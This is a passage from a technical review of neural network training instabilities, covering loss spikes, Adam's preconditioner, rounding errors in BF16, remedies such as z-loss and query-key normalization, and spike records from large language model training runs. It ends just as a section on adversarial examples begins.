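Litman presents this as the reason training is forced to 2/η, but the explanation depends heavily on the condition on the steps. On a parabola with curvature 10 and η = 0.1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step and stops. The formula holds, even though the curvature is 10 throughout and the threshold is 20. The theorem rules out long trajectories with curvature far below the threshold, but it doesn't explain why a network's curvature rises instead of its steps shrinking to zero.

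His bifurcation analysis also describes how oscillation begins near a minimum. An orbit between two positions branches off at the critical value of η, and the fourth-order shape of the loss determines whether the orbit exists above or below that value. In two-layer linear networks, it appears just above the critical value and grows from zero size, so oscillation begins gradually. In the two-weight network, for example, the flattest minimum, (1, 1), has a sharpness of 2, so the critical step size is 1. At η = 1.1, gradient descent has no flatter minimum to move to, but the oscillation stays bounded, and both weights can jump together between about 0.81 and 1.12 forever.

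Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and track its centre and extent. The centre moves according to the average gradient at the two ends. Both quantities change smoothly even when the weights jump back and forth, so differential equations can describe them. Unlike the central flow, these equations don't impose a sharpness of 2/η. On a parabola, the rod shrinks if the curvature S is below 2/η and grows if it is above. On the loss ½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴, whose curvature decreases away from x = 0, a rod that starts small grows only until its half-length is √((S − 2/η)/Q).

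Rod Flow matched the accuracy of central flows on representative networks and takes less computation. It is meant to model the steady oscillation late in training. Regis and Chewi consider it hard for any continuous model to capture the violent fluctuations that occur when the curvature first reaches 2/η.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

None of these accounts explains progressive sharpening in general. Damian and colleagues assume it, as do Regis and Chewi, and the central flows paper explicitly leaves it unexplained.

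In some toy models, sharpness rises because the weights have to grow to fit the target, and larger weights in the other layers make the output more sensitive to each one. For example, the three-layer chain from the section on plateaus, with loss ½(abc − 1)² and all weights starting at 0.01, has a sharpness of 0.01 at the start and 3 at the minimum (1, 1, 1). Weight growth can't fully explain the rise in a network with normalization layers, because the output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights before those layers. Yet the largest rise that Cohen and colleagues report, from 6.3 to 2,227.6, was in such a network.

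The measured sharpening was weaker in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. Under one standard way of scaling the weights, theory predicts that sharpening vanishes as the width goes to infinity, because the Hessian then hardly changes during training. An explanation of sharpening would therefore have to involve how a network of finite width changes its internal features as it learns.

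## Loss spikes reproduced in small models

Some failures of large language models appear only at a scale where training runs are too expensive to repeat. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a way to reproduce two of these failures in small models that are cheap to train.

### Raising the learning rate until training fails

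Their method was to train small transformers at ever higher learning rates until they showed a failure known from large runs, then test whether the large-scale remedy worked there too. They tried seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 at each model size and summarised the results in one number:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*]

Here L(η) is the final loss on held-out text, L₀ is the loss before training, and L* is the lowest final loss at any of the learning rates. The cap at L₀ keeps a single run that diverged from dominating the average. With the paper's vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, an untrained model has a loss of about 10.4. If six learning rates reach a loss of 3 and the seventh diverges and is capped at 10.4, the sensitivity is about 1.1.

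Sensitivity rose with model size, and faster with depth than with width. Longer warm-up reduced it. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two failures, both slow divergences, and did not study spikes that rise and recover quickly.

### Attention logits

Attention weights come from a softmax over attention logits, zᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes for positions i and j. Multiplying both the query and key weights by ten multiplies the logits by a hundred. When one logit far exceeds the rest, softmax puts nearly all the attention on that logit's position, and almost no gradient passes back through the softmax.

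Dehghani and colleagues had seen this problem in an image model with 22 billion weights. They solved it with query-key normalization, which rescales each query and key to a standard size before the model takes their dot product. This limits every logit to √d (8 for d = 64) times any scale factors the normalization layer learns.

Wortsman and colleagues found the same growth in attention logits in small models. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without normalization, but with it, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The failure also occurred in a version of attention without softmax, so saturated attention weights can't be the whole cause.

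They then used the small models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating model size to the largest logit at step 2,000. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would cross 10,000. When they trained that model without normalization, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

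### Output logits and z-loss

The other failure occurs in the last layer, where the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. In models trained without weight decay (a small pull of every weight towards zero), the logits drifted to very negative values late in training. This happened at every size tested, including a model with only 2.4 million weights at a learning rate of 0.1.

The remedy, z-loss, comes from the team that trained Google's language model PaLM. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss L:

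L + λ(ln Z)², with Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and λ = 10⁻⁴

Adding the same number a to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax divides by Z and the factor eᵃ cancels. Cross-entropy therefore does not stop the logits from drifting together. The shift adds a to ln Z, however, so z-loss discourages it. The penalty is 0.01 at ln Z = −10 and 1 at ln Z = −100. Wortsman and colleagues found that z-loss removed the instability in their experiments, and that weight decay also helped in the larger models. They did not explain why this drift should damage training when it leaves every prediction unchanged.

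### How Adam can cause a spike by itself

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, minimised the loss ½x² with Adam and got spikes at learning rates far below 2, the limit for plain gradient descent. This loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the spikes can't come from the weights entering a sharper region. As x approaches the minimum, √v shrinks along with the gradient, so the effective step η/√v grows. At every learning rate tested, the loss jumped when the effective step reached about 38, the stability threshold for β₁ = 0.9 and a curvature of 1.

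Crossing the threshold doesn't have to cause a spike. If v responds quickly to the growing gradients, training only oscillates at the edge of stability. When β₂ is close to 1, v responds slowly. A single gradient has to be about 32 times √v to double v at β₂ = 0.999, but only 4.6 times √v at β₂ = 0.95.

In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the effective curvature crossed its threshold at step 782. The gradients began to grow, but √v kept falling by 0.5% per step until step 845, enough to increase the effective step size by another 37% over those 63 steps. When v rose, the loss came back down. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely and the loss oscillated without spiking.

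The preconditioned sharpness can exceed its threshold before the loss rises, because the gradient may still point mostly in stable directions. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the preconditioned curvature along the gradient. In one small network, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, but the loss spiked only at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too. Mini-batch noise makes this curvature measurement erratic, so for a 10-million-weight transformer they required it to stay above the threshold for three consecutive steps. All seven spikes in that run met this condition.

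Their largest test was a transformer with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked repeatedly at β₂ = 0.999. They examined one spike in detail, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand, and the curvature along the gradient then exceeded the threshold. Lowering β₂ consistently reduced the number of spikes.

The intervention on β₂ is good evidence that Adam's slow divisor contributes to spikes, though Bai and colleagues think it probably acts together with changes in the loss's curvature. The result is compatible with the theorem of Zhang, Li and colleagues described earlier, in which Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1, because that theorem concerns where training eventually ends up and allows spikes on the way. For ½x² with β₁ = 0, Bai and colleagues prove that even a learning rate decaying as 1/√t can't keep every step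 stable if β₂ is sufficiently close to 1.

### An earlier theory from larger models

In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta had also traced spikes to layers with shrinking gradients. They studied four language models of 7 to 546 billion weights. In their account, the problem starts when the gradients of an early layer fall well below Adam's constant c = 10⁻⁸. The constant then dominates the divisor, and the layer's weights almost stop changing. Because the batches are also very large, successive gradients become nearly identical, and m/√v approaches +1 or −1 for every weight. Eventually an unusual batch raises the gradients above c. Every weight in the layer then moves by nearly the full learning rate at once, which produces still larger gradients and a chain reaction.

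In the 546-billion-weight model, gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did. The two smallest models had neither explosive spikes nor layers in this state. This evidence is observational. Part of the theory is also weak, because Molybog and colleagues rely on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs. For independent Gaussian entries, the cosine between the two is about 0.80 when the number of dimensions is large, so moving every weight by the same amount would still lead mostly downhill. The predicted divergence then depends on their assumption that the average curvature grows in proportion to the number of weights.

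The two theories also differ on the role of β₂. Molybog and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95 in all four models, so a low value did not prevent spikes in the largest one. In Bai and colleagues' theory, the divisor becomes too small and then recovers too slowly, and no unusual batch is needed. In Molybog and colleagues' theory, the constant c hides the small divisor until an unusual batch exposes it.

Measurements by Wortsman and colleagues support the early part of the Molybog theory. Gradients shrank as models grew, and at 4.8 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.3 they were about as small as c. Lowering c to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. Bai and colleagues suppressed a spike in a small network by raising c to 0.1 when the spike began. The two results are compatible because gradients in the small network were around 0.01, so raising c mainly acted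 as a sudden cut in step size for all the weights. In the large model, a c of 10⁻⁶ would have made some layers nearly stop updating while others kept changing.

### Bad data or an unstable state?

A loss spike often coincides with a particular batch, so bad examples in the data are an obvious possible cause. Removing them should then prevent the spikes. But if the weights and the optimizer have become unstable, another batch will soon trigger a spike even without those examples.

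*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tested both ideas on short spikes in a 162-million-weight model. Leaving out as few as 0.2% of the tokens, those with extreme losses, eliminated the major spikes but consistently slowed training. Leaving them out works partly because a few tokens account for most of the visible peak. In the most extreme prediction, the text ended in "Command" and the correct continuation was "ery", but the model put almost all its probability on "ible", for a loss of 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. This sensitivity to ordinary words suggests that the model was in an abnormal state.

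The researchers also skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and returned the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed. Engineers training large models use a much stronger intervention, in which they may go back about 100 steps and skip hundreds of batches, so this result doesn't show that their method is useless.

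Changing the network had a larger effect. Short spikes occurred when the normalization layers had no learnable scale factors. Adding these factors, with the same data and random seeds, eliminated the spikes in all five pairs of runs.

Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, made a 1.3-billion-weight transformer spike by raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999. They compared two runs that used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Ordinary fluctuations in the training loss occurred at the same steps in both runs, but the spikes did not, so a single bad batch can't be enough to cause a spike.

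Tian and Paquette also produced spikes in a linear regression model using plain mini-batch gradient descent. The model's loss is quadratic, so its curvature is constant, and neither Adam nor changing curvature was needed to cause the spikes. Mini-batch noise moves the weights in a random walk, and its effects on the loss normally average out over many directions. If a few directions are much steeper than the rest, the loss surges whenever the random walk moves far along one of them. Spikes appeared when the inputs had this uneven structure and the learning rate was just below the point of divergence. A simulation based on this model distinguished the spiky settings of the transformer from the normal one, but it didn't predict when the spikes would occur and failed to reproduce much of the measured change in loss.

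Data quality can still matter, but the noisy-data runs of Zhang, Garg and colleagues diverged with only some random seeds. The evidence best fits an explanation in which the state of the weights and the optimizer makes a spike possible and a batch determines when it begins.

### Late divergence and rounding

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* mainly studies a failure it calls a time bomb, in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then the loss climbs and never recovers. The researchers trained 404-million-weight models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered the best use of computation at that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves for most of training before the one with the higher rate failed. Shorter runs can end before the problem appears.

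Output logits grew before these failures. As with z-loss, the open question is why their size would matter, since in exact arithmetic adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the gradient. But computers round numbers, and most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

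Two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both gives −1,025 and −1,024, which leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. But BF16 rounds both logits to −1,024, so the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. If the second token is correct, its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69 nats. Subtracting the largest logit before taking exponentials, as many softmax programs do, can't restore the difference that rounding removed.

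The researchers varied only the output layer's precision to test whether rounding causes the late failures. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, using five random seeds per setting. The table shows how many runs failed at each peak learning rate, with a dash where they report no result.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
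| 16-bit multiplication, 32-bit storage | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit multiplication and storage | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, runs with 16-bit storage failed earliest and those with 32-bit storage failed later. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but training stayed stable, so growth alone did not cause failure within this period. With no failures in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45%.

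In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the usual loss calculation with one that avoids certain rounding errors in the gradient. With 16-bit multiplication and 32-bit storage, none of the five runs failed, even though the rounding error in the logits kept growing. Gradient errors therefore contributed to the original failures in that setting. With 16-bit storage, the same correction only delayed failure.

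### Why momentum SGD on the output layer helps

The output layer has one row of weights eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is sᵢ = eᵢ·h, where h is the network's final activation vector. The gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the token's predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The pᵢ and the yᵢ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary.

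Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum takes steps that are weighted sums of past gradients, so the steps also add up to zero, and without weight decay the average row never moves. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so its steps need not sum to zero. For example, gradients of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three tokens sum to zero. If their typical sizes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, Adam scales them to −1, 1 and 2, which sum to 2. Over many steps the average row drifts, and the average logit drifts with it.

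*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* therefore proposes training the output layer with momentum SGD and the rest of the network with Adam. This combination, z-loss, and a method that subtracts the average row after every step each prevented the late failures and kept the rounding error small.

The researchers also compared these methods in the networks prone to short spikes. With 404 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the final loss was 3.161 with z-loss and 3.186 with momentum SGD. At a learning rate of 0.3, momentum SGD still reached 3.167, while training with z-loss diverged and ended at 6.588. Momentum SGD's advantage is thus that it works over a wider range of learning rates. It needed a momentum coefficient of 0.99, because without Adam's rescaling the rows for rare tokens get very small updates. It also gave a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies when the output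 layer used 16-bit storage. In a single comparison at 1.4 billion weights, it reached a lower loss than Adam with or without the other remedies.

### Rounding errors in attention

A similar broken balance can occur inside attention. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million weights using FlashAttention-3, a fast program for computing attention. Training was stable for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 nats higher than with 32-bit attention.

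They froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated the backward pass of two of its 24 layers in 32-bit arithmetic, which left the outputs and the loss unchanged. The gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100, so nearly all of the original gradient had been numerical error.

For each query, the gradients with respect to the attention logits sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the query's gradient. Rounding makes this sum slightly nonzero, which adds an error to the query's gradient equal to the sum times the average key. In an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first coordinate, the true gradient in that coordinate is zero, but the rounded calculation gives −24. Restoring the zero sum after rounding brought the final loss to the level of 32-bit attention and made each training step 4.7% slower.

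This experiment shows that growing attention logits can be a result of numerical error as well as a source of instability. In models that differed only in how they computed attention, the typical logit in the two affected layers stayed below 10 with accurate gradients but reached 40,000 or more with inaccurate ones. One of the runs with such large logits remained stable to the end after Chen and colleagues had repaired a different rounding error in the forward pass, so the limit of 10,000 that Wortsman and colleagues observed is not universal.

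This kind of damage can show up very late in the loss curve. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately reduced the precision of the attention backward pass in a model with 8 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Over n samples, errors with a consistent direction add up in proportion to n, while random ones grow only as √n. The weight updates should therefore become concentrated in a few directions. In one run, this concentration appeared about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient were still falling.

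### From small models to large ones

A high learning rate can produce the same symptom as a large model, but for a different reason. Molybog and colleagues warned that spikes in small models may have different causes from those in large models and need different remedies, so they studied large runs directly. Wortsman and colleagues' successful prediction covered one step up in size, to 4.8 billion weights. The largest model in the K2-Horizon family has about 13,000 times as many weights as the models in the precision experiment.

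The small experiments also use settings chosen to bring out one mechanism. Bai et al. and Tian and Paquette got their spikes with β₂ = 0.999, whereas many large runs use 0.95. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* studied late divergence without weight decay, which would have delayed it, and with query-key normalization, which removes a competing cause. These settings make the causal tests clearer, but the results don't show how often each mechanism occurs in production.

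Training length is another obstacle. The 28-million-weight models were trained on about 570 tokens per weight. A model with 375 billion weights would need more than 200 trillion tokens to match that ratio. But the number of updates may matter instead, because in preliminary tests the failure came earlier with smaller batches, which mean more updates for the same number of tokens. Until someone separates the effects of tokens per weight and number of updates, small models can't be used to predict when a large one would fail.

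Some proposed causes are easier to check at full scale than others. Engineers could directly measure whether rounding error is growing by recomputing the output logits of one batch in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes little time compared with training. Tracking the curvature along the gradient is much harder, and Bai and colleagues consider it computationally demanding for models well beyond 200 million weights.

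## Records of large training runs

### How engineers respond to spikes

Google's 2022 language model PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, is the best-known early case of loss spikes in a large training run. *COPUS* reports roughly 20 spikes. According to Molybog and colleagues, engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data seen just before and during the spike. When they later trained on the skipped batches from a different state of the model, no spikes appeared.

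The batches therefore could not cause a spike on their own, but this doesn't show that the engineers had to skip them. A restart that also skips data changes both the data and the state of the run, and separating the two effects requires a control run. Meta's engineers had similar trouble with OPT in the same year and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

Later teams varied the procedure. In *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team training a model with 65 billion weights restarted after two large spikes, but first let training continue for a few steps to study the failures. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a less drastic method, used on a model with 300 billion weights. The software skips only the update that spiked and mixes its examples into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the software also lowers the learning rate. The team found that spikes of a few steps did little harm,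 but longer ones sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to random guessing. The K2-V2 team rolled back only for long spikes, because these sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

Engineers could trace some loss spikes to a trigger. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through a whole sequence. In the same run, duplicated texts caused 16 regular downward spikes in each phase of training, presumably because repeated text is easy to predict. The loss at any step depends partly on the text in the batch, so a jump doesn't always mean the weights have become unstable. *COPUS* attributes another group of spikes to increases in batch size. The learning rate rose with the batch size, but for a few steps Adam's divisor still reflected the older gradients.

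### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* gives a much more detailed record, and the team has released the training logs of all six models. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. It uses only about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights per token.

The team's spike detector, outlined in the first section, gives each loss value a score:

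z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is a rolling median of recent losses, and MAD is the median distance of those losses from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. A few large spikes would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, which could hide the next spike, but they barely change medians.

An episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15. The threshold at that point was therefore only about 0.06 above the median. If the noise were normally distributed, z would exceed 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million steps.

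In the table, "kept" episodes lie on the path that led to the final model, and "discarded" ones lie on branches the team abandoned by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually resumed from the latest one, so the team counts only longer rewinds as rollbacks.

| Model (weights) | Steps | Kept episodes | Discarded episodes | Rollbacks | Share of episodes in first 40% of run |
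|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

In the largest model's first phase, 69% of the episodes were on discarded branches, so the finished model's loss curve shows less than a third of them. However, the count of 184 discarded episodes overstates the number of independent failures, because a spike is counted again each time the run replays the same steps.

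Half of the kept episodes in this phase lasted four steps or fewer. The longer ones were much more serious. On one discarded branch, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still too high when the branch ended after more than 400 steps. The team returned to a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike, and training passed the same point normally on the replay. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of training, or about 141 billion tokens.

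The 3.7-billion-weight and 36-billion-weight models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller model had 225 kept episodes and the larger had 30. Neither the data nor a larger number of weights can explain this difference. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

### A spike that kept coming back

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed the run from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked in five of them by step 199,542. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point.

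Spikes then appeared later in the run, near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats in the monitor, because engineers can take repeated failures at one step as a sign that the checkpoint itself may be bad.

Failures at almost the same step suggest that each attempt used the same batches in the same order. If so, those batches caused no spike after the rollback to step 196,000, which agrees with the PaLM test. But with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, training after that rollback would have reached the same weights and failed again. A possible explanation is that large runs add numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the resulting rounding differences had about 3,500 steps to grow instead of 40.

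The monitor that triggered these restarts is simpler than the detector the team used for counting. Every 30 minutes, it looks for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. This rule ignores brief spikes, but its limits suit only one range of losses. After the team changed the data for phase 2, the normal loss was about 1.0, so the lower limit no longer separated healthy steps from bad ones.

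### How much warning the gradient gives

Engineers who want to act before a spike might watch the length of the gradient. The K2-Horizon team estimated how the chance of a spike depended on the gradient's length over the preceding 100 steps, after allowing for other recent spikes and restarts. Only its length in the last ten steps was clearly associated with a spike. When the logarithm of the gradient's length was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2.

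This is too weak to serve as a useful warning. Spikes began at roughly one step in a thousand in phase 1, so doubling the odds raises the chance at any given step to only about 0.2%. The team also suspects that the rise is the beginning of the spike itself. Gradient clipping was active throughout and shortened about 1.5% of the gradients in phase 1, but it did not prevent these spikes.

### When spikes occur

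In the earlier training run of K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-V2* therefore advises engineers to expect trouble early. In K2-Horizon, every run except the smallest model's had 43% to 67% of its spikes in that period, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly.

The K2-Horizon team hypothesizes that the learning rate explains the difference between the runs. The learning rate fell gradually during training for K2-V2 and the smallest K2-Horizon model, but stayed at its peak after warm-up in the other K2-Horizon runs. The hypothesis fits the theory, because a lower learning rate raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable. But the one K2-Horizon model with a falling learning rate also had the fewest weights, a smaller vocabulary and the least data.

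Later training of the largest model offers some further support. Over another 24,500 steps at a tenth of the peak learning rate, all ten kept episodes were barely above the threshold, with scores of at most 5.8. The data and the length of the training sequences had also changed, so the lower learning rate may not be the only reason.

### Outliers in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. Rollbacks let training resume but did not prevent further spikes. The team noticed that spikes always accompanied unusually large values (outliers) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make these outliers worse.

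Their first remedy, anticipatory routing, breaks the direct link between the latest weights and the choice of experts. At step t, the network computes its activations with the current weights but uses expert choices computed with weights from some steps earlier. To avoid keeping two copies of the network in memory, the software loads the batch for step t early, makes the choices then, and stores them. Anticipatory routing makes training about 20% slower, so the team turned it on only after a spike, together with a short rollback, and later returned to normal training, which kept the overall slowdown negligible.

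The second remedy limits the values inside the experts. Each expert computes a linear part and a gate from its input, then multiplies them. If both grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold. DeepSeek restricted the linear part to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so the product cannot exceed about 100 in size. This clamping removed the outliers, and the team saw no loss of performance.

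Both methods worked in practice, but the team says it does not sufficiently understand why. Outliers have only been observed to occur with spikes. Clamping gives stronger evidence of a causal link because it acts directly on the outliers, but the team used it throughout training for both final models, so those runs provide no comparison without it.

DeepSeek-V4 also weakens an argument for blaming spikes on Adam. In 2023, Molybog and colleagues pointed out that Adam was the only element common to all large training experiments up to then. DeepSeek used Adam only for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization layers. It trained most weights with Muon, which doesn't keep a running average of squared gradients for each weight. Adam divides its updates by the square root of that average, which changes slowly. This can still cause spikes, as the small experiments showed, but it is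 unlikely to be the direct source of outliers in layers that Muon trains.

### Expert collapse in Trinity Large

Routing can also cause a plateau. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights and 256 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, four of which process each token. In the first few runs, the loss at first fell normally and the experts shared the work about evenly. Then the router sent more and more tokens to some experts until others collapsed, and both the loss and the benchmark scores stopped improving.

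The team tracked this with a measure of overload:

MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load

The measure of load imbalance is 0 when all experts process equally many tokens. In Trinity Large, it would reach 63 if a single expert processed every token. In the failed runs, it stayed stable for a while, then climbed suddenly as the experts collapsed. The plateau in these runs, unlike those in solvable models, came with a visible fault elsewhere in the network, so engineers had a reason not to wait for the loss to drop again.

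Lowering the learning rate and two adjustments to the normalization layers each helped for a while, but the collapse returned. With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

- a new method of balancing the load between experts;
- 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic in the linear layers;
- z-loss, the penalty on drifting output logits;
- an extra penalty on uneven routing within a sequence;
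- six ordinary layers before the first mixture-of-experts layer, instead of three;
- a rule that stops attention from crossing between documents in the same sequence.

Each expert has an adjustable bias that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. The usual balancing method changes this bias by the same amount at every step, so the bias keeps oscillating around the right value, as happens with the clipped gradient on a parabola. The new method makes smaller changes as the expert's load approaches the average and smooths them with momentum.

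Training then remained stable, but the team had no time to test the changes separately. One of them, the z-loss penalty, played no part in the initial recovery because a software bug had set its weight to zero. The largest output logit kept growing until the team introduced z-loss partway through training. They had to use a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilised the network.

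Sirovatka and colleagues also suspected the order of the data. Their software split long documents across consecutive batches, which made some batches unusually one-sided. In a small experiment, drawing pieces from many documents at random made extreme gradients much rarer. When they used this method for the last phase of the large run, step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data mixture changed at the same time.

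### Limiting attention logits under Muon

Trinity Large used Muon for its hidden layers, and earlier work had found that attention logits grow more under Muon than under Adam. The Trinity team responded with query-key normalization. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025), also trained with Muon, capped the logits by adjusting the weights instead. After an update, the training program checks the largest attention logit in each head and, only in heads where it exceeds a set limit, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For example, if the logit is four times the limit, halving both sets of weights brings it back to the limit.

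### Spikes in two scientific models

The most systematic search for a cause is in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of MIST, a family of transformers with up to 1.8 billion weights that read molecular structures as text. The loss sometimes jumped and stayed high. Training continued, but the model failed to converge, so an unnoticed spike could waste the rest of the run.

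At this size they could repeat the training with different settings. Switching from 16-bit mixed precision to full 32-bit arithmetic made no difference, so these failures differ from the late divergence that rounding caused in small language models. The spikes also appeared on three types of processor, with different tokenizers and with different random orders of the data. A much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss, and stronger weight decay only delayed them. Models with fewer than ten layers had no spikes.

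Wadell and colleagues solved the problem by lowering β₂ in their optimizer, a relative of Adam for large batches, and moving the normalization layers ahead of the layers they feed. Tests with and without these changes indicated that both were important. The benefit of a lower β₂ is consistent with the small experiments on Adam's slow divisor. The researchers also found an abnormal pattern in the feedforward weights immediately after a spike, but the spike could have caused this pattern rather than resulted from it.

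*BioMatrix* (2026) describes two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained on biological sequences, molecular structures and text. Their loss spiked several times, mostly in the early and middle parts of training, and recovered within a small number of steps without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had almost the same loss on held-out data.

That comparison covers average prediction error, which can miss damage to particular abilities. In a later training stage of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-weight model, the score on a general knowledge benchmark fell by about 28 percentage points without a spike in the loss, then recovered by the next evaluation. Comparing benchmark scores from before and after each BioMatrix spike would be a stronger test of whether the spikes were harmless.

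### Runs reported without spikes

Some teams report no loss spikes. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) credits its smooth run to a particular arrangement of normalization layers and small initial weights. Trinity Large used a similar arrangement, and its report also claims zero spikes. These results suggest that the arrangement helps, but neither team trained a full-size copy without it.

These claims are also hard to compare with K2-Horizon's counts. The K2-Horizon detector counted the single-step jump from 0.89 to 1.07 as an episode, but it would be easy to overlook on a plot of a whole run. Trinity's claim covers only the run that finished, not the earlier ones in which experts collapsed. If K2-Horizon's counts were limited in the same way, most of its largest model's phase 1 episodes would be excluded.

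Most failed runs never become public. *K2-Horizon* notes that developers who release a model's weights rarely release its intermediate states or explain their decisions. The published records come from teams that chose to describe their problems, usually after producing a model that worked, so these records can't show how often large runs fail.

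## Attack experiments: how small input changes cause errors

Attack experiments test a finished network by searching for a small input change that causes an error.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let h(x) be the class a network assigns to input x, and y the correct class. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call x + δ an adversarial example if

h(x) = y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and h(x + δ) ≠ y

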